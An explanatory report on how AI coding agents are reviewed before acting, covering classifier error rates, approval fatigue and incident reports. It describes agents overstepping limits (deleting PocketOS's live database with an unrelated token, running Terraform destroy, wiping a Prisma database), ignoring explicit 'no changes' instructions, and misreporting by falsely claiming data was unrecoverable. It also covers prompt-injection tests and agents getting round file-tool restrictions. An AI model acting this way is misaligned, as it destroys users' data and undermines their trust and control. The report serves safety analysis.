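Anthropic tested the stages on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real cases where the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and on artificial attempts to send data outside.

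| | Ordinary actions stopped | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage cuts false rejections from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 ordinary actions, but lets more of the wrong actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

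The 17% corresponds to nine misses out of 52, a sample so small that the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% is harder to interpret because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52. It may be an average over repeated runs.

The 52 cases also aren't a random sample of harmful actions. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. They exclude overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on it.

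### Is the second stage worth its misses?

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong. In 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would stop about nine of the ten wrong ones and 850 right ones, so only about one stop in 90 would be justified. With both stages, the classifier would stop about eight wrong actions and 40 right ones, so one stop in six would be justified. If the first stage ran alone and every stop interrupted a person, that person would soon learn to ignore the interruptions.

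Whether the second stage is worth having depends on the possible loss. For the production change that gains 100 dollars or loses 5,000, it is worth having if the risk of a wrong action is below about 1.5%, assuming that each false rejection loses the whole gain. But Anthropic says that the agent usually finds another way after a refusal. If a false rejection costs only five dollars of extra work, that threshold falls to about 0.08%.

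A company could therefore use both stages for routine commands and only the stricter first stage for changes that could cause large losses. This would wrongly reject more of those changes, which would be acceptable if the agent could recover without asking a person each time.

Anthropic wrote in the engineering post that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully.

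### People and the classifier on the same commands

By August, Anthropic had compared the classifier with people directly. It paid 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and missed only six that they had blocked.

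By those counts, a second check by a person would have added little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of these, or about 5%, which is lower than their overall catch rate. Both missed the other 110, compared with about 100 expected if their mistakes had been independent.

Anthropic's testers did much worse than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who refused between 45% and 76% of wrong requests. Half of the requests in that experiment were wrong, while the testers met a single dangerous one among many harmless prompts, which is closer to ordinary work. But neither group had its own files at stake.

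The study also provides a rare measurement of approval fatigue. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan had to assume such a decline when modeling a tiring reviewer. Part of the drop could come from differences between people, since those who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest.

A reviewer with a miss rate of 86% is of little use under the rule for acting, asking or refraining. If the other figures for the production change stay the same, asking is the best choice only when the risk is between about 1.0% and 2.1%. A classifier that has a miss rate of 17%, rejects 0.4% of right actions and costs one cent per check is worth consulting when the risk is between about 0.01% and 10%. The classifier can be useful even if it is fairly unreliable, because each check costs so little.

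### Does auto mode reduce harm in real use?

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model assessed how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

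These figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to compare between modes. Suppose two modes have the same number of sessions and six cases of serious harm each. If the safety system flags 100 sessions in one mode and 250 in the other, the shares are 6% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode, so they may give the agent different work in each.

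Separately, the AI safety company Apollo Research ran artificial attacks against the classifier, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. After the change, auto mode caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had withheld, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were designed to find failures.

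Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could make agents do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the classifier's effect. An automatic reviewer made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19.03% of attempts succeeded without approval checks and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer after the test.

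Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The February figures on automatic approval therefore come from a period when users had to opt in to more autonomy, which they now get unless they choose more review. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

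### Automatic review at Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, also uses a classifier to review agents' actions. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can often continue by a safer route, and the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

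The company reported these figures about its own product, and they measure convenience. A classifier that blocked 4% of actions at random would have the same block rate. The 40% and the 7% aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of actions and the other is a share of chats.

Gomes and McPeak explain how Cursor looks for errors. The company labelled 6,122 actions from about 12 hours of its developers' sessions and added invented cases of serious harm, because real ones were too rare in normal work. It also ran the same case several times. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the developers took this as a sign that their instructions were unclear. Gomes and McPeak don't report a miss rate.

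*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, gives illustrative figures for 10,000 actions by the company's programming agent, Codex, in internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval, but a second agent reviews them instead and denies seven. After four of the denials Codex finds a safer way, and after the other three it stops to ask the user.

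The reviewing agent missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, which suggests a false rejection rate of about 0.9%. But this assumes every user approval was correct. If users approved some dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, some of those rejections were right.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that automatic review does not guarantee security. The seven denials in 10,000 actions also don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. If ten of the 720 requests were wrong and the reviewer missed 9.7% of those ten, about one wrong action would go ahead in every 10,000.

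### Independent tests

Researchers outside these companies have found much higher error rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

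Part of this reflects the design, because 93 of the 253 actions were project file edits that auto mode allows without review. Among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it stopped 29.7% of the wrong ones and 31.9% of the right ones, so a refusal was almost no evidence that an action was wrong.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They did find a kind of action for which a classifier is a poor substitute for the user. If someone asks an agent to remove "the old test server" and there are two, the user knows which one they meant, but the classifier may have no way to find out. Asking the user is most valuable in such cases. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic's later improvements.

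*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several automatic reviewers on two sets of simulated programming tasks, SABER and YoloFS-Ext. In SABER, carrying out a request in the obvious way can do harm. In YoloFS-Ext, the harm isn't visible in the text of the command. The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a second model what changed. It then keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

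| Approval system | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless tasks blocked, YoloFS-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they share the same agent, reviewing model and surrounding software. The row without approval came from different software. The auto mode results don't measure Anthropic's deployed product, because the researchers ran its classifier on an OpenAI model.

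The reviewing model in Caper blocked far more harmless tasks when it couldn't see an action's effects, yet more of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With only the full conversation to go on, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks in YoloFS-Ext, and 17.6% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. With a report of the actual effects, the figures were 1.0% and 7.8%. Caper gets this information by making the action temporarily reversible, much like renaming a database table before deleting it. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't undo effects that leave the isolated copy, so it can't test a real payment in advance.

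### How often agents overstep

Estimating the number of harmful actions from these error rates requires knowing how often agents propose something wrong. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using about 7,500 runs of four programming agents on harmless tasks. In three products with permissive settings, the agent did something outside the task's scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. In the fourth, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%.

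The difference suggests that asking for approval helps, but the products differ in other ways. The figures are shares of whole runs in scenarios built to reveal overreach, so they are too high to use as the risk of a single ordinary tool call.

In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when its instructions stated what it was authorised to do. When Qu and colleagues removed that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios. A company that estimates its agent's error rate from carefully worded test tasks may therefore set an approval threshold far too lenient for the requests people actually type.

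## Incident reports of unapproved deletions, system changes and payments

Qu and colleagues tested agents in simulated workspaces, so nobody lost anything when the agents overstepped. Incident reports describe the same kind of mistake with real data. A detailed report can show which fact the agent lacked, how long it would have taken to find out, and whether the loss was permanent, but incident reports can't show how often these mistakes happen.

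### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, dates the deletion of PocketOS's live database to 24 April 2026. A day later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

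Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request containing the token and the volume's ID, and Railway's software deleted the volume, which held the live database, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the database and its backups disappeared in nine seconds.

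Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He describes the same steps, prints the same request and confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. He and Crane disagree about why it did. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating one didn't make it obvious which to choose.

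The agent didn't know that the volume belonged to the live system, or that Railway deleted volumes immediately when a request came through its programming interface. It could have found out both within minutes by looking up which service was using the volume and reading Railway's documentation, which stated that the call would permanently delete the volume and its data. A Railway employee had quoted that sentence to another customer who lost a volume on 13 April, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Asking Crane would have been even quicker, since he knew he hadn't requested a deletion.

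Suppose, using invented figures, that the deletion would have gained PocketOS $100 if right and lost it $10,000 if wrong. With the reviewer from the earlier calculation, who misses 20% of wrong actions, the agent should ask for approval if the chance that the volume is live is between about 0.09% and 4.4%. Above 4.4%, it should abandon the deletion and look for another way to fix the credential.

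### The rule against destructive commands

The agent's written instructions prohibited this kind of action. When Crane asked it afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

The message, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model asked to explain an action produces a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the action. The message does show that the rule was available to the model when it wrote the reply. The rule was clearly meant to apply more widely, but its wording is about Git and didn't cover the agent's command, which deleted a volume at a hosting company.

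Crane concludes that written instructions only advise a model, so the software receiving the request has to enforce the limits. He wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. He also suggests making the sender type the volume's name, but this would protect less, because an agent that can find a token can probably type a name.

### What PocketOS lost in the end

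Many reports of the incident rely on Crane's first post, which he wrote before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. At that point PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

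TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the result as a full data-loss event. It also reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment, whereas Crane says the task was in staging and only the token gave access beyond it.

Both parties later said that the data had been restored. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper confirmed the 30 minutes, counting from when he and Crane connected. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored it "apparently in full".

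The backups still existed, but the deletion had hidden them in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disaster recovery, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Railway's staff could therefore reverse a deletion that the documentation called permanent, but customers could not. In Waghmare and Sufi's classes, the deletion belongs in R3 (hard to recover) rather than R4 (irreversible).

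The harm was still considerable. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes on Friday, but more than 30 hours later he still had no answer about recovery. He announced the recovery on Sunday. The repair took half an hour, so most of the disruption came from waiting for it to begin. An agent that rates an action by whether anyone could undo it would overlook the harm caused by that wait.

The recovery also depended on which command the agent had used. Another Railway customer erased the contents of a live database with a command run inside the database, then cited PocketOS and asked for the same help. The reply in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the cases were very different, because Railway keeps a snapshot when a whole volume is deleted. If PocketOS's agent had emptied the database instead of deleting the volume, the data might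 have been harder to recover.

Before the incident, people who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. This gave the least protection to agents, which act faster than people and may understand less about what they are deleting. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay for both kinds of deletion. Crane noticed the loss the same day, so with that delay he could probably have cancelled the deletion himself.

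### An outage at DataTalks.Club

Crane hadn't asked for any deletions. In an outage that news outlets covered in March 2026, the owner did want his agent to delete something, but not everything.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, and was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Claude advised him not to put both sites on the same infrastructure, but he didn't think a separate setup was worth the money and trouble. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates or destroys whole systems to match a written description. It keeps a state file listing what already exists. Fortune (2026) reports that Grigorev had a new laptop, and the agent didn't have access to the state file.

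Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it halfway and had Claude identify the duplicates. He then supplied the missing file, expecting Claude to finish the clean-up before using it. Claude instead ran Terraform's destroy command, which removes what the state file lists, and the file included DataTalks.Club. The command took down both sites and deleted a database holding two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. AWS support helped him restore the data within about a day.

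Grigorev wanted to delete only the duplicates, but the agent lacked that information, and he didn't know that the command would also remove the live site. Terraform can list the changes it is about to make, and a list that included the course database would have shown him the mistake as soon as he read it. A short question would have been valuable because each side had information the other needed, much like the operator and the robot in Tong's warehouse.

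Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. He has also added protection against deletion and plans to test regularly whether his backups can be restored. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he now pays 10% more for AWS as a result.

### A comparison command that emptied a database

Reading the command would have helped less in a case from July 2026. A developer posting as Alone_Ad_3375 reported on Reddit that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had emptied the live database of a personal project. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 28 July and presents it as an unconfirmed report. The news articles about it rely on the developer's own posts.

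As Antipov (2026) retells it in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. After about ten minutes, the agent used a command from Prisma, a database management tool, that compares two versions of a structure. Prisma does this by rebuilding a version in a "shadow" database, which is meant to be disposable. The agent gave the live database's address instead of a shadow database's, so Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated instructions that didn't include two of the tables.

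The tool's maker confirms that this can happen. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. This supports the reported mechanism but not the details of this session.

Someone reviewing the command would have seen a request to compare two structures, with a database address in one of its fields. To reject it, they would have needed to know that Prisma wipes whatever is at that address and to recognise the address as the live one. Software could catch the mistake more easily by refusing to run when the shadow and live databases are the same. Prisma had only a sentence in its documentation warning people not to use the same address for both. Madden says version 8 has no shadow database. He is promoting a product, but removing a dangerous step protects users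 without relying on a reviewer.

In this case the loss was small. According to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*, the developer restored 96 pages. Another 21 had no backup, but a program had generated them, so the developer could recreate them in minutes. The command was as destructive as the one at PocketOS, where customers arrived on Saturday to collect cars, but this project had almost no users.

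### When the answer was already no

Asking for approval is useful if the agent doesn't already have an answer. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had already told it repeatedly to make no changes, but it deleted his live database anyway. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

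Waiting for more information would not have helped, because Lemkin had already given the answer. He needed software that blocked the command. The agent's false statement about recovery could also have done harm, since a user who believes that deleted data is gone may stop looking for it. An agent's wrong opinion about reversibility can therefore do harm after an action as well as before it.

A developer described a similar failure in September 2026, in a Reddit post that has since been deleted. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* treats the event as alleged. The developer had told Claude Code to copy a set of programs, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. In the last one, the agent was clearing out an old test folder that contained 614 junctions, which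 look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to files stored elsewhere. These junctions led to the originals, so the clean-up deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds.

The agent was meant to delete only about 7,300 files but deleted about 55,550. Counting the files first would have taken seconds and shown that something was wrong. If the agent deleted files at a steady pace, a developer who noticed and interrupted it after 20 seconds would already have lost more than 9,000 live files.

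The clean-up also destroyed the file contents and history stored in Git, the project's version control system, so Git still listed thousands of filenames but couldn't restore the files. There was apparently no copy on another computer. Readers suggested file-recovery software, but the post is gone, so it is unclear whether the developer recovered anything.

### A payment that three people approved

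Bank staff using ordinary software, not an AI agent, made one well-documented mistaken payment. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent them almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

A federal court in New York later examined how this happened. To keep the principal of the loan inside the bank, staff had to fill in three fields in the payment software, but they filled in only one. Citibank required three people to approve a payment of this size, and all three believed that one field was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but not how much. Since the bank did intend to pay interest, the warning looked normal.

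All three reviewers shared the same wrong belief, so the second and third approvals added no information. A prompt that showed the total would have given them the missing fact. Stopping the payment at that point would also have been cheaper than recovering it later, because some lenders refused to return about 500 million dollars. The trial court ruled in 2021 that they could keep the money. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2022, so the payment proved reversible after two years of litigation.

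### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Single cases can't show which problems are common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is the first systematic collection of reports of agents misusing files on their users' computers. It covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws.

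The 290 reports exclude duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Only 158 of them describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack that would work, and 83 point out a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. A report could be labelled with several causes.

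| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model chose an action the user didn't intend | 130 |
| The model didn't follow instructions | 56 |
| The model followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| A safeguard failed or the agent got around it | 147 |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict | 130 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 |

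Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports, six of which had both automatic approval and an uninformative prompt. In the 80 cases of automatic approval, the software didn't ask users to review the action, so they didn't overlook anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links the two problems by arguing that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to approve everything. This is plausible and fits what programmers told Salerno and colleagues, but a count of causes can't show that one led to the other.

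A strict safeguard can also lead to data loss if a user turns it off for one task and forgets to turn it back on. One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The collection also shows that the text of a command can reveal little about what it will do. One agent tried to delete a file named ~ (a tilde) and deleted the user's home folder instead, because on many systems a tilde that isn't quoted or escaped stands for that folder. In 77 reports, an agent could avoid a restriction on its file tools by using a general command line. For example, an agent that can't open a file with one tool may print its contents with another.

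PocketOS's experience with written rules is common in the collection. In 38 of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, the model ignored an instruction it had. In 28, the software had cut the instruction from the model's working text while shortening a long session to make room. Some reports had both problems. A better model might solve the first problem, but it still couldn't follow an instruction it no longer receives.

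### How often people could recover

For the 207 reports of harm or working attacks, the researchers also recorded whether the damage could be repaired. Where this was known, the damage was at least partly permanent in 40% of reports, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to repair in 31%. Among reports that indicated when the affected user noticed, the user noticed immediately in 83%.

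If people usually notice at once, even a short period of soft deletion could save most of the data. But the 83% is probably too high for agents in general, because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. The reports of unnoticed harm come from security researchers and mostly concern stolen passwords and keys, where a longer undo period can't undo the theft.

Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them about the harm. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. The agents in the Prisma and junction cases were unusual in stopping and reporting the damage.

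The share of losses reported as permanent depends on when people write their reports. PocketOS appeared to have lost three months of data on Saturday 25 April, but had it back on Sunday. Someone who reports a loss in the first hour and recovers the files the next day may never update the report. Losses that are easily reversed are also likely to be underreported, since a person who restores a file with one command has little reason to write about it.

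### What incident reports can't measure

To calculate a rate, one would need to know how many actions agents took without causing harm. The 158 confirmed incidents would amount to about one in 6,300 sessions if there were a million sessions, or one in 6.3 million if there were a billion. Even a reliable session count wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

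The collection contains 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but this doesn't show that Cursor is safer. The numbers also depend on how many people use each product, what they use it for and where they report problems. Because 205 of the 290 reports come from GitHub, a product whose users report faults there would be overrepresented.

Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. That share alone doesn't show whether it adds risk, because automatic approval may be just as common in ordinary use. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with all permission checks switched off. But comparing the two figures can't settle the question, because they cover different products and periods, and a report may not mention the user's settings.

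Incident reports also can't show whether agents are more dangerous than people. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google's cloud service, with no AI agent involved, deleted the systems of a fund with 124 billion dollars. Copies in another region didn't help, just as the snapshots at DataTalks.Club didn't, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. A fair comparison would count mistakes by people and agents doing the same tasks with the same access. It would also include the extra work that agents make possible, since an agent with half a person's error rate does more damage in total if it takes ten times as many actions.

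The losses that asking for approval would have prevented are the hardest to estimate, because reports rarely include the deletions that a reviewer stopped. If one product attempts 100 bad deletions and 99 are blocked, it may produce a single report, the same as a product that attempts only one and has none blocked.

Asking Crane for approval might not have prevented the deletion. He would probably have refused a request to delete his live database, but the agent took the volume for a staging volume, and the actual request identified it only by a string of letters and digits. Crane might have approved a prompt that read "delete staging volume 3d2c42fb".

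Suppose an agent makes 1,001 requests, one of which would lose 10,000 dollars. Asking a person to approve every request, at 5 dollars each, costs about 5,000 dollars. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong actions prevents 8,000 dollars of losses on average, so asking is worthwhile if the right actions the reviewer rejects by mistake cost less than about 3,000 dollars. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's study, prevents only 1,360 dollars, so asking about every request costs more than it saves, although the incident report would be the same with either reviewer.

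## Rules set by companies, payment systems and governments

A company that sets an approval threshold rarely knows how often its agent is wrong or how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Most published rules therefore rely on things that are easier to observe, such as the type of action, the amount of money involved, or whether anyone can undo the result.

### Amazon's tiers for agents

AWS publishes two pieces of advice that sort agents' actions differently. The security advice, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sorts them by type. An agent may read data by itself, but a low-risk change needs one reviewer's approval. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

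AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which is about reliability, sorts actions by impact and reversibility.

| Tier | Actions | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | Acts |
| Notify | Medium-risk | Acts, and the operator is aware of it |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | Waits for a person's approval |

A company can't fully follow both the security advice and the reliability advice. For example, only the security advice requires a reviewer when an agent corrects a typo in a document with saved versions. The two also differ on the 50-dollar deletion from the earlier example, which a snapshot can restore. The calculated threshold agrees with the reliability advice in that case, since asking is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 17%. But software can detect a delete command more easily than it can determine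 whether the deletion is reversible. Neither list mentions software releases, so a company has to decide for itself whether they need approval.

Neither scheme uses the agent's own confidence. In the security advice, fixed rules choose the tier, and they can also use signals such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. AWS warns that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request could be tricked into rating it low-risk, so it allows a model's opinion only as an extra input that the fixed rules check again. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, uses a language model as its classifier.

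AWS also limits standing approvals, which let an agent repeat an action without asking again. Each one should cover a specific command, form of request or resource, and be revocable. High-risk actions should be excluded or need regular reconfirmation. AWS advises against approving every future action of a given type, which is close to what many Claude Code users did when they wrote rules broad enough to allow almost anything.

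### What agent products ask about

Developers build their own tiers into products. The companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. OpenAI's system card for Operator, an agent that uses websites, sets out three levels. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, presumably including purchases. On sensitive sites such as email, it works only while the user watches. It declines some high-risk operations.

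These levels depend on the type of action and the site. They also include a way to refrain, which Roitman's rule lacks.

Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets the developer decide when an agent needs approval. The agent can pause before a particular function, show the user the function's name and details, and ask for a yes or no. It can also hand the whole call to the developer's application, which can check, change or reject it. A developer could use the first option for a deletion and the second for a purchase whose amount may need correcting.

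Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, has a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action before it takes effect, and an autopilot mode, in which it acts with full autonomy. AWS presents these modes as a version of its tiers, but as described, each mode treats a typo correction and a deletion alike. The level of review depends on how much the user trusts the whole workflow.

Claude Code now sends commands that delete data or release software to the auto mode classifier by default, so one developer's users may have to confirm an action that another developer's users never see.

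### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be asleep, on holiday or busy with other requests. In both documents, AWS warns against approval systems without a time limit, because the agent can then wait forever. When time runs out, the request should go to a second reviewer or a manager, or the software should fall back on a safe default, which AWS says typically means blocking the action. AWS lets the company decide how long the wait should be.

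Automatically approving a request when it times out is equivalent to having a reviewer who misses every mistake. As in the earlier calculation, for the production change with a 1% risk, it is better to refuse overnight and ask a fresh reviewer in the morning if the extra delay costs less than 33 dollars. At a 5% risk, automatic approval after a timeout loses 155 dollars on average.

If a deletion is refused, someone can still approve it later, but once it has happened it is too late to refuse. Approving requests automatically after a timeout also makes it easy for an attacker to get a harmful request through by sending it at three in the morning, when nobody is likely to respond, and waiting.

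Blocking an action when an approval request times out isn't always the safe default, though. If an agent asks overnight to suspend an account that an intruder is using, blocking the suspension lets the intruder keep access until morning. A suspension is easy to reverse, so automatic approval after the timeout is probably better in this case. A company could choose the default separately for each kind of action and prefer the outcome that people can still correct.

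The agent also needs to be told that its request expired and was not rejected. Otherwise it may drop a useful task, or look for another route to the same goal before anyone has considered the request.

### Which payments can come back

The cost of a mistaken payment depends partly on how the money is sent. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, a blog post by fintechpov, gives a rough ranking.

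| Payment | Chance of getting it back |
|---|---|
| Card payment | Good but not guaranteed; a dispute can take days to months |
| Some US bank transfers through the ACH network | Good for certain returns, over a similar period |
| Bank wire | Recall is possible but difficult |
| Instant payment without a recall right | Low |
| Cryptocurrency | Typically none once the network has confirmed the payment |

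The ranking is a practitioner's summary and doesn't give legal deadlines. Getting money back from the recipient also differs from getting a refund from a bank, where the bank bears the loss. UK banks must reimburse customers for unauthorised card fraud, for example after a theft, according to Lewis Silkin's *Banks to have greater flexibility when setting future contactless limits* (2025). A customer who gave an agent permission to pay may find it hard to argue that a mistaken payment was unauthorised.

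A payment limit can change greatly depending on whether the payment is reversible. With the earlier figures and a 1% error rate, an agent should ask about any payment that could lose more than about 870 dollars. If it can recover a mistaken card payment 80% of the time at a cost of 20 dollars, the limit for card payments rises to about 4,300 dollars, while the limit for cryptocurrency stays at 870.

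A payment can also pass every ordinary check and still be both wrong and final. In one of fintechpov's examples, an agent pays a supplier in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. The amount is normal and the address is on the approved list, but the agent sends the tokens over the wrong blockchain, where the supplier can't use that address. Simulating the payment beforehand doesn't catch the mistake, because the simulation shows only that the payment will go through.

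fintechpov proposes sending a tiny payment first and paying the rest only after the supplier confirms receipt through a separate, trusted channel. If no confirmation arrives, the agent should refrain. With a 1% chance of a wrong destination and a payment of 5,000 dollars, a perfectly reliable test avoids an average loss of about 50 dollars, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. But a test can mislead. If the small payment takes a different route from the large one, its success says little.

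### Why one payment isn't enough to count

Suppose a company lets its customer service agent issue refunds of up to 100 dollars without approval. The agent misreads the refund policy and issues 50 refunds of 90 dollars. None of them needs approval, and they total 4,500 dollars. If the company also set a limit of 300 dollars a day, the agent could issue three refunds, worth 270 dollars, before the fourth went to a reviewer.

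According to fintechpov, budgeting for such losses, as companies do for fraud, works when mistakes are independent of each other, but an agent can repeat a single mistake many times before anyone notices. If each of the 50 refunds has a separate 1% chance of being wrong, the average loss is 45 dollars and a loss of several hundred is very unlikely. If there is instead a 1% chance that the agent has misread the policy and gets all 50 wrong, the average loss is still 45 dollars, but the company loses either nothing or 4,500 dollars.

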